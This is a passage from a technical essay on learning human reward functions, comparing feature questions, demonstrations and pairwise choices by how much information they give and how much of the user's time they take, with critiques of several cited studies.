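When 60 per cent of people always ignore the attribute, the threshold of 2 classifies 43 per cent of people correctly, compared with 40 per cent for assuming that everybody pays attention. Another threshold works much better, but the best one depends on how many people ignore the attribute, which is what the researcher wants to find out. When people ignore the attribute in only 20 per cent of questions, and which questions those are varies, even the best threshold does no better than assuming that nobody ignores anything.

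This was also a fairly easy test. Among simulated people who paid attention, the average weight was two standard deviations above zero, so hardly any had weights close to zero.

If a model doesn't account for people ignoring an attribute in some questions but not others, its estimates for all the other attributes become biased too. When the same people always ignore the attribute, only the estimate of its own weight is biased. Mariel and colleagues could remove the bias in both cases by setting the weight to zero wherever a simulated person had ignored the attribute. But their simulated people reported without error what they had ignored, unlike the drivers in Sydney.

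Scarpa, Zanoli and colleagues (2012), in *Inferred and Stated Attribute Non-attendance in Food Choice Experiments*, used people's choices of beef and chicken to compare the two ways of inferring non-attendance. They found neither clearly better, although the latent-class models fit the data more closely. A closer fit doesn't show that people in the zero class ignored anything, for the reason Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues give.

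### A robot that points out what it is unsure about

No analysis of the choices can separate inattention from indifference if both have the same effect on them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* shows this with a formula for demonstrations. The probability that a person demonstrates a given motion is proportional to

exp(ρ₁w₁x₁ + ρ₂w₂x₂ + …)

where xⱼ is the motion's total on feature j, wⱼ is the reward weight and ρⱼ is the attention she gives the feature. If ρⱼ is zero, the term disappears whatever the weight is. If wⱼ is zero, it disappears whatever the attention is. Only the product affects the probability, so a person with a weight of 2 who pays half attention also looks the same as one with a weight of 1 who pays full attention. The formula for choices in *Asking Smarter Questions* contains the same product.

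The proposed solution, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), has the robot find the features that the person may have neglected and ask about them. Someone who takes care to keep a cup away from a laptop will do so in every demonstration. If she isn't thinking about the laptop, the distance will vary a lot. ASQ therefore measures the variance of each feature across demonstrations and compares it with simulations in which robots either pursued that feature or disregarded it. For every possible set U of neglected features, it calculates

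P(U | variances) ∝ P(U) × P(variance of feature 1 | U) × P(variance of feature 2 | U) × …

and picks the most probable set.

High variance can also mean that she doesn't care about the feature, so the robot asks for more demonstrations with a message such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". It assumes she pays high attention to the named feature and low attention to the rest in the new demonstrations, and the reverse in the old ones. It then fits one set of reward weights to both. If she still passes the laptop at widely varying distances after reading the message, she probably doesn't mind how close the cup gets.

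A learner that only offers choices can't detect neglect in this way, because it sets the examples' feature values itself. It could still ask the follow-up question. Detection by variance can also mislead when a feature never had a chance to vary, because its low variance makes it look as if the person had controlled it carefully.

In simulations, a robot arm carried coffee across a table. The reward depended on the distance to a laptop, the distance to a person, the height above the table and how upright the cup was. The simulated user gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, then up to five more that focused on whatever the robot asked about. ASQ learned better rewards than a method that asked about random features, though when two features were neglected, the size of the gain depended on which two. When height was the neglected feature, the learned rewards were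 good from the start, because motions that did well on the other three features also tended to stay low.

In a study with a real robot, 12 people gave extra demonstrations under three conditions. The robot either just asked for them, first showed the motion it had learned, or named the feature it was unsure about. The normalised reward rose by 0.021 on average when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it just asked and by 0.016 when it showed its motion. However, only the 0.021 rise relied on the assumption that people had concentrated on the neglected feature. When the researchers applied that assumption to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without it, the reward fell by 0.017 even when the robot named the feature.

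The benefit therefore came from the question and the assumption together. The question justifies the assumption, since most people reported emphasising the feature that the robot had named. After seeing the robot's motion, they often misjudged which feature was the problem. Workload did not differ significantly, and five people preferred seeing the motion while five preferred the explanation.

Neither experiment tested whether ASQ can recognise indifference. The researchers told participants that all four goals mattered, and every feature that the simulated users neglected was relevant to them. One set of simulations also included four irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple, but GPT-5.2 screened the list before the robot looked for neglected features. Because this screening was based on what a typical person would want, the robot will never ask about an unusual concern that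 GPT-5.2 removes. *Robots That Know What to Ask* suggests an extension in which the robot asks whether a feature matters before requesting demonstrations.

### Features that matter only in some situations

A weight of zero for a feature can be right in one situation and wrong in another. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a robot that can pass right over a stove that is switched off but should keep its distance when the stove is hot. The user values safety equally in both cases, and only the importance of distance from the stove changes.

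A linear reward with one weight for distance from the stove can't represent a preference for distance that depends on whether the stove is hot. Suppose the user's true weight is 2 when the stove is hot and 0 when it is off, and the user always chooses between two robot motions that differ by one unit of distance. If the stove is hot in half the pairs, the user picks the more distant motion 69 per cent of the time, and the learner fits a weight of 0.80, which is too low when the stove is hot and too high when it is off. If the stove is hot in one pair out of ten, the fitted weight falls to 0.15, and an l1 penalty with β = 0.1 removes the feature. The learner would then treat distance from the stove as irrelevant even when the stove is hot and distance prevents damage.

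Forsey-Smerek and colleagues replace each feature with a calibrated feature, a small neural network that takes the original value and the whole situation and returns a value between 0 and 1. When the stove is off, it should return the same value at every distance from the stove. The reward is a weighted sum of these values, so the same weight can work whether the stove is on or off. The network learns from answers about which of two situations respects the feature better, and an answer of "equivalent" shows where the feature makes no difference.

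They compared calibrated features with networks that had to learn the effect of context from choices between whole situations. Each method received 100 answers to learn about one context-dependent feature, then learned new reward functions from a few further choices. After five to ten of these choices, calibrated features were up to 15 per cent more accurate.

But the networks did not fully learn when a feature is irrelevant. Their output still changed with the original feature when the stove was off or the cup was empty. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute this to the randomly drawn training pairs, which can miss important situations. The problem didn't appear in their study with 12 people, where each context had only a few fixed levels.

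Participants in that study also differed in such preferences. When the robot carried a sharp utensil near a person, six participants wanted roughly the same relationship between sharpness and distance, and the other six described five variations on it. A designer could start from the common pattern but would have to adjust it for about half of the users.

### When silence is informative

Peng and colleagues assume that the user wants the learner to understand her, and this assumption is the best defence of treating her silence about a feature as evidence that it is irrelevant. It fits the philosopher Paul Grice's view that cooperative speakers give as much information as the conversation needs and no more. If smell affected the forager's choice and she knows that the robot is learning from her explanation, she has a reason to mention smell.

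How much her silence reveals depends on two probabilities. Let m be the probability that she mentions smell if it is relevant, and f the probability that she mentions it if it isn't. When she doesn't mention it, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that smell is relevant by

(1 − m) / (1 − f)

In this example, the probability that smell is relevant starts at 1/3, and the user mentions irrelevant features 5 per cent of the time (f = 0.05). If she mentions relevant features 90 per cent of the time (m = 0.9), failing to mention smell once lowers the probability to 0.05. If she mentions them only 40 per cent of the time, it falls to 0.24. If both mushrooms smell the same, she has no reason to mention smell whether or not it is relevant, so m and f are about equal and the probability stays at about 1/3.

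The question she is answering also affects m. If the robot asks which feature decided her choice, she can name only one, so leaving out smell shows at most that it counted for less. If the robot asks her to list everything that matters to her, leaving out smell is much stronger evidence that it doesn't matter. Repeated omissions add little evidence if they have the same cause each time. For example, a forager who can't smell because of a cold will leave smell out of all 20 explanations.

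Grice's principle can even mislead the learner. Cooperative speakers leave out whatever they think the listener already knows, so a passenger who says she preferred a drive "because it was faster" may not mention that it also avoided the pedestrians. The learner would then be wrong to conclude that safety is irrelevant to her.

Hess's rail survey offers some support for treating unmentioned features as irrelevant. People who said they had ignored an attribute gave it, on average, 20 to 32 per cent of the weight that others did. But they were answering a direct question, which should be more reliable evidence than a failure to mention the attribute, so the drop in weight is probably smaller for attributes that people simply leave out.

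Hess's survey also had a second stage, in which each person made six more choices without the attributes they claimed to have ignored. He found no consistent change in how people valued the remaining attributes. The value of wifi fell from £5.02 to £3.64 among people who hadn't claimed to ignore it, but it fell by almost as much among those who said they ignored nothing and so saw the same attributes in both stages. Removing attributes that people say they ignore therefore seems to do little harm to the estimates for the others, at least with five familiar attributes.

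### A hard zero or a push towards zero

The same survey shows how costly it is to set these weights to exactly zero. Hess fitted three models to the first-stage choices:

| Treatment of attributes that people said they ignored | Total log-probability of 7,328 choices |
|---|---|
| Same weight as for everyone else | −5,685.9 |
| Weight of zero | −5,491.0 |
| Separate weight, estimated from the choices | −5,465.6 |

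Setting the weights to zero achieved 88 per cent of the improvement that separate weights did, and needed three fewer estimates. The remaining difference is statistically clear but is only about 0.003 per choice. Zero weights are therefore a good approximation for predicting the average traveller's choices, but they would be a worse one for an individual who would pay £5 for wifi despite saying she ignored it.

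Her later choices cannot correct such a mistake under a hard mask or a hard zero, but they can under a soft prior, which gives the unmentioned feature only a low probability of being relevant.

Even with a soft prior, a learner that is too confident that unmentioned features are irrelevant will be slow to correct its mistakes. Suppose smell has a true weight of 1, and the forager chooses between pairs that differ by one step in smell alone. If her silence has lowered the learner's probability that smell matters to 0.05, it takes about 27 such choices, on average, to bring it back to one half. Starting from 0.24, it takes about 10. The learner therefore needs a realistic value for m, the chance that people mention a feature that matters to them. Researchers could measure m by giving people a reward function to work from, as Peng and colleagues did, and counting how many of the relevant features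 they mention.

Setting a feature's weight to exactly zero is reasonable when the user has read the full list and rejected the feature outright, and when a mistake would do little harm. Otherwise a soft prior favoring zero is safer, since it loses little if the user's silence did mean indifference. A soft prior doesn't help if a user choosing mushrooms hasn't noticed their smell, because all her choices will then fit a weight of zero for smell. Someone has to let her smell a mushroom and then ask her again.

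## How many answers each approach needs, and what they cost the user

Asking a user for another answer or for an explanation takes her time. One argument for fixing the features beforehand is that her time is better spent on more choices, because learning which features matter along with their weights takes more time than it saves. The opposing argument is that one explanation can replace many choices. Both claims are about quantities, so it helps to put numbers on them.

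### What sparsity saves without any questions

The error rates of Yao and colleagues can be compared for a long list of features and a short one:

| What the learner knows | Rate | 1,000 features, 10 matter | Six features, one matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any feature may matter | d | 1,000 | 6 |
| Few features matter, but not which | k log(d/k) | 46 | 1.8 |
| Exactly which features matter | k | 10 | 1 |

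The last row gives the ordinary rate for a list of only k features. The entries omit constant factors, so the number of choices needed for a given accuracy is proportional to them.

For the long list, most of the saving comes from the step from 1,000 to 46, which requires no extra work from the user because the learner only has to assume that most weights are zero. Feature questions can at best reduce the 46 to 10. If 100 choices were enough for a learner that knew the ten features, then going by the rates, one that didn't would need about 460. A user would save time by naming her ten features if that took less time than making 360 choices. On the short list, a learner that needs 20 choices when it knows the feature would need about 36 when it doesn't, so knowing the feature would save only about 16 choices.

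The missing constants could change these figures a lot. With six features of which three matter, the middle rate is 3 log 2 ≈ 2.1, which is lower than the 3 for a learner that already knows which features matter. A learner without that knowledge can't need fewer answers, so the constants must make up the difference. The lower bound also doesn't cover a list of six features, so the six-feature figures are only a rough guide.

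### Counting bits

Counting bits avoids the unknown constants. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick 10 features out of 1,000, so identifying the right ten takes about 78 bits. If each relevant weight is −2, −1, 1 or 2, learning the weights takes another 20 bits. So about four fifths of the information the learner needs is about which features matter.

Finding the ten features out of 1,000 takes at least 78 choices, because each choice yields at most 1 bit. Naming a feature yields at most log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits. Eight answers would be enough by this measure, but the user needs ten because she names one feature at a time. The extra bits come from the order in which she names them, which may hint at which weights are largest. Finding the one feature out of six that a forager cares about takes 2.6 bits, which requires at least three choices or one named feature.

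Real answers yield much less information. When two mushrooms differ by 1 in reward, the forager picks the better one with probability 0.73, and even the most informative such choice yields only 0.16 bits. At that rate, the learner needs almost 490 choices to get 78 bits. With a reward gap of 2, the maximum is 0.47 bits per choice. The learner gets these amounts only if it considers both answers equally likely beforehand.

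Feature answers lose information too. A user can only name a feature that differs between the two examples. If price dominates her decisions, she may say "price" ten times, and the tenth answer adds very little.

The user may also name the wrong feature, and how much this matters depends heavily on the error model. Suppose that the formula of Basu and colleagues holds with ρ = 2.5, that only one feature matters, with a weight of 1, and that all features differ by one unit. The user then names the right feature with a probability of 0.71 from a list of six, but 0.012 from a list of 1,000, because the formula gives each of the 999 irrelevant features a small chance and these add up. With 1,000 features, an answer that could have carried 10 bits carries 0.03, less than a choice does.

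People presumably don't pick irrelevant features at random from a long list, so the formula probably greatly underestimates how reliable their answers are when there are many features. A designer who copies it from a driving task with seven features to a task with 1,000 will get a learner that gives the user's answers almost no weight.

### When a feature question is worth its time

Suppose a choice takes t_c seconds and yields I_c bits. Asking which feature decided it takes another t_f seconds and yields another I_f bits. Asking for both beats spending the same time on choices alone if

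(I_c + I_f) / (t_c + t_f) > I_c / t_c

Multiplying out and cancelling the common term leaves

I_f / I_c > t_f / t_c

If the feature question takes three times as long as another choice, it is worth asking only if it yields more than three times the information. It should be compared with the best choice the program could offer next, which may involve a different pair. In the earlier example, the feature question about the large red box and the small blue one yielded 0.61 bits, and a choice between mismatched boxes yielded 0.16, so the question is worth asking if it takes less than 3.8 times as long as that choice.

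The ratio changes as the learner finds out more. Suppose the forager cares about one of six features, which has a weight of 1, and the learner only has to find out which. All six favoured the mushroom she has just chosen, so they are still equally probable. The learner can ask which feature decided her choice, or show her a new pair in which some features favour A and the rest favour B. All features differ by one unit, and ρ is again 2.5:

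| Times she has already named colour | Bits from asking which feature decided | Bits from the best new choice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0.16 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 3.6 |

If the question takes five times as long as a choice, the program should ask it once and then go back to choices. If it takes half as long as a choice, the program should keep asking it while it still needs to know which feature matters. These figures depend on ρ, which the pilot study of Basu and colleagues put at 3.8. That value would raise the information from the first answer from 1.04 bits to 1.9.

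The rule also wrongly treats all bits as equally valuable. Knowing whether the forager cares about shape is useless if every mushroom she will be offered is round. A better version would replace bits with the expected reduction in regret, though this would take more computation. t_f can also stand for annoyance as well as seconds, since a user who gives up provides no more bits of either kind.

### Ten drivers and twenty questions

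To use the rule, a designer needs the two ratios for real people. The pilot study offers a clue about how much information a choice gives. Basu and colleagues estimated the rationality coefficient for choices at 1.6 when users answered no feature questions and at 5.65 when they did. For a pair whose rewards differ by 1, this raises the chance of picking the better option from 83 to 99.6 per cent, and the most information a choice can yield from 0.35 to 0.97 bits.

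If the feature question caused this, it would be worth asking even if the learner did not use the answers. Having to give a reason might make people look more carefully, and most users in the pilot thought it had improved their choices (an average of 6.0 on a 7-point scale).

But Basu and colleagues warn that the pairs were different too. When their program is going to ask about features, it picks pairs that differ on very few features, which may be easier to judge. The pilot also had only a few users, and the researchers had to estimate each user's true weights before estimating how reliably she followed them. Showing the same pairs with and without the feature question would separate the two explanations.

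The main study had 10 students, each with at least a year's driving experience. Each student answered 20 questions of each type and could skip any they were unsure about. The program learned one reward function from the 20 plain choices and another from the 20 choices with features. In 10 new traffic situations, each student then compared the best manoeuvre under one function with the best under the other.

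Participants picked the manoeuvre learned with feature questions 74 per cent of the time. They also rated it higher on whether it matched what they wanted, whether they expected it, whether they would ride in the car, and whether it balanced safety and efficiency. All four differences were statistically significant (F(1, 175) between 10.00 and 15.05). Because participants judged by their own preferences, this is the most relevant evidence that feature questions improve what a robot learns.

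This evidence compares the approaches over equal numbers of questions, not equal time. Twenty questions that also ask about features can require 40 answers. If naming a feature takes as long as choosing, the fair comparison is with 40 plain choices, and the paper reports no answer times. The participants said they would answer feature questions to help the car learn, even if this was extra work, but they were ten students already comfortable with the questions and may be more patient than most car owners.

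### Thirty-six foragers

Peng and colleagues recorded how long participants took. They recruited 36 people online, split them into three groups of 12, and gave each person 30 pairs of mushrooms, five for each of six reward functions. The first group only chose between the mushrooms in each pair. The second also compared them feature by feature, and the third did both and described in words what mattered.

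Reward models trained on the last group's answers learned fastest, especially when few features mattered. The paper again plots this against the number of examples rather than minutes.

Participants rated the task on 7-point scales afterwards. These are the tests of each group against the people who only chose:

| Outcome | Choices and feature comparisons | Choices, feature comparisons and descriptions |
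|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of describing preferences | Harder (t = 2.31, p = 0.02) | No significant difference (t = 0.16, p = 0.43) |
| Frustration | More (t = −3.07, p = 0.01) | No significant difference (t = −0.87, p = 0.19) |
| Time on the task | Longer (t = −1.86, p = 0.03) | No significant difference (t = −0.24, p = 0.41) |

Peng and colleagues conclude that describing what matters is more natural than judging every feature, and that their full method doesn't add significantly to the user's effort. The table is a strange basis for these conclusions, because participants in the last column did everything those in the middle column did and also wrote descriptions. Extra work shouldn't make a task quicker and less frustrating. Perhaps writing a description first made the feature comparisons easier, but a simpler explanation is that the groups happened to contain different people.

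With groups this small, such accidents are likely. If descriptions slowed people down by half a standard deviation, a test with 12 people per group would detect it only about a third of the time. The result for time is compatible with descriptions slowing people down by almost one standard deviation or speeding them up by three quarters of one. Finding no significant difference doesn't show that the effort is equal. Researchers would need around 70 people in each of two independent groups to show that the groups differ by less than half a standard deviation.

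The tests also have a reporting problem. Peng and colleagues give 11 degrees of freedom throughout, where two independent groups of 12 would normally give 22. Eleven would fit a paired test on 12 people, but nobody was in two groups, so it may only be a misprint. The printed p values for whether people felt they could communicate their preferences accurately (0.08 for t = −1.81 and 0.77 for t = 0.29) fit 22 degrees of freedom, but only in a two-tailed test, and Peng and colleagues say they used one-tailed tests. The choice matters for the time result in the middle column, where t = −1.86 with 22 degrees of freedom gives a p value of about 0.04 in a one-tailed test and 0.08 in a two-tailed one.

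A bigger problem is that the researchers gave participants the reward functions and trained them to calculate each mushroom's score. Participants therefore had to do arithmetic to make a choice but could see at a glance which features were relevant. A forager with her own preferences may know at once which mushroom she wants but struggle to say why. The study therefore probably makes descriptions look easier, relative to choices, than they would be in real use.

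The feature comparisons are a poor bargain even on the paper's own figures, since they add six answers per pair and supply only directions.

### How long answers take

More recent studies have timed richer answers, though most of these answers were much longer than the name of a feature. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators judged which of two chatbot replies was more helpful or more harmless, with "neutral" as a third option. They then watched a replay of their own session and explained their reasoning aloud. A judgement took 56 to 57 seconds on average, and the explanation took another 275 to 309 seconds, roughly five times as long.

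Language models then predicted each annotator's other judgements from one to eight examples. Adding the explanations to the examples raised accuracy from 48.9 to 50.5 per cent on harmlessness and from 50.1 to 53.7 per cent on helpfulness, where guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.

These figures allow a rough comparison at equal time. In the time it takes to make and explain one judgement, an annotator could make about six without explanations. The next table shows accuracy by the number of examples, averaged over the models and over examples with and without explanations:

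| Examples shown to the model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.4% | 49.1% |
| 2 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 51.9% |
| 8 | 50.3% | 51.9% |

Going from one example to four added 5.6 points on harmlessness, against 1.6 from explanations, and took less of the annotator's time. On helpfulness it added 2.8 points, against 3.6 from explanations. Beyond four examples, more judgements added almost nothing, so an explanation may then be a better use of time. The reverse held in the toy example with six features, where the first explanation helped most. The plateau may reflect how these language models use examples more than how much information the judgements contain, since a reward model that updates its weights should keep improving for longer. The averages from He and colleagues also include examples with records of mouse movements and clicks, which tended to lower accuracy.

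An explanation of nearly five minutes is an extreme case. If a user takes five seconds to tap "colour" after a choice that took her 57 seconds, t_f / t_c is 0.09, and the question is worth asking even if it yields only a tenth as much information as another choice. The five seconds are a guess, but the time a choice takes clearly varies with the material. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people took around 10 seconds per judgement of image captions. At that speed, the same question would need to yield at least half as much information as a choice to be worth asking. Feature questions should therefore take relatively little time compared with choices when examples are slow to read or watch, provided the user can answer while she still remembers the examples.

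Judging many features separately can take longer than making one overall choice. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers assessed legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. Scoring one document against an expert's list of criteria took a median of 4.73 minutes, compared with 1.92 minutes for choosing between two documents. The choices favoured the document intended to be better 67 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the scores. On about three quarters of the individual criteria, documents from different levels got the same score.

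The lawyers applied somebody else's criteria to one document at a time rather than explaining their own choices. Quality also correlated with length, and Yang and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the choices' advantage over chance was associated with length. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that breaking a judgement into features makes it more informative. If the list leaves out what experts notice, they spend more time and the learner gets less information.

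Speaking in their own words may be easier for users than either. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) compared a questionnaire, pairwise choices, and comments in the user's own words as ways to set up an assistive robot for people with paralysis. Comments ran from 4 to 226 words, and users found them less of a burden than the pairwise choices on every part of a standard workload survey. But the pairwise method asked about every pair of settings, up to 153, with a 30-minute cut-off. A sensible program would not ask all of those questions, and one that picked 15 informative pairs might have been much less of a burden.

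### The comparison at equal time

A program can ask for reasons on only some choices. If giving a reason takes five times as long as making a choice, asking for one on every fourth choice adds 125 per cent to the user's time, compared with 500 per cent for asking on every choice. By the rule above, the program should ask for reasons where I_f / I_c is highest, which is usually early on and whenever two features keep varying together.

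It is still unclear whether asking users about features works better than asking them for more choices. The studies of feature questions hold the number of examples equal and let the time vary. Researchers have compared other kinds of answer over equal time. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts judged robot motions shown in groups or in pairs, and the group interface produced more preferences in the same amount of time but required more mental effort.

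We still need a comparison, at equal user time, between well-chosen pairs alone and fewer such pairs with an occasional question about which feature decided the choice. The experiment proposed for correlated features could include this mixed approach as a fifth condition. Recording the seconds spent on every answer would be almost as useful as the result, because designers could then put their own t_f and t_c into the rule. A feature question that is worth asking when answers about mushrooms take four seconds could easily take too much of the user's time when explanations of chatbot replies take five minutes.
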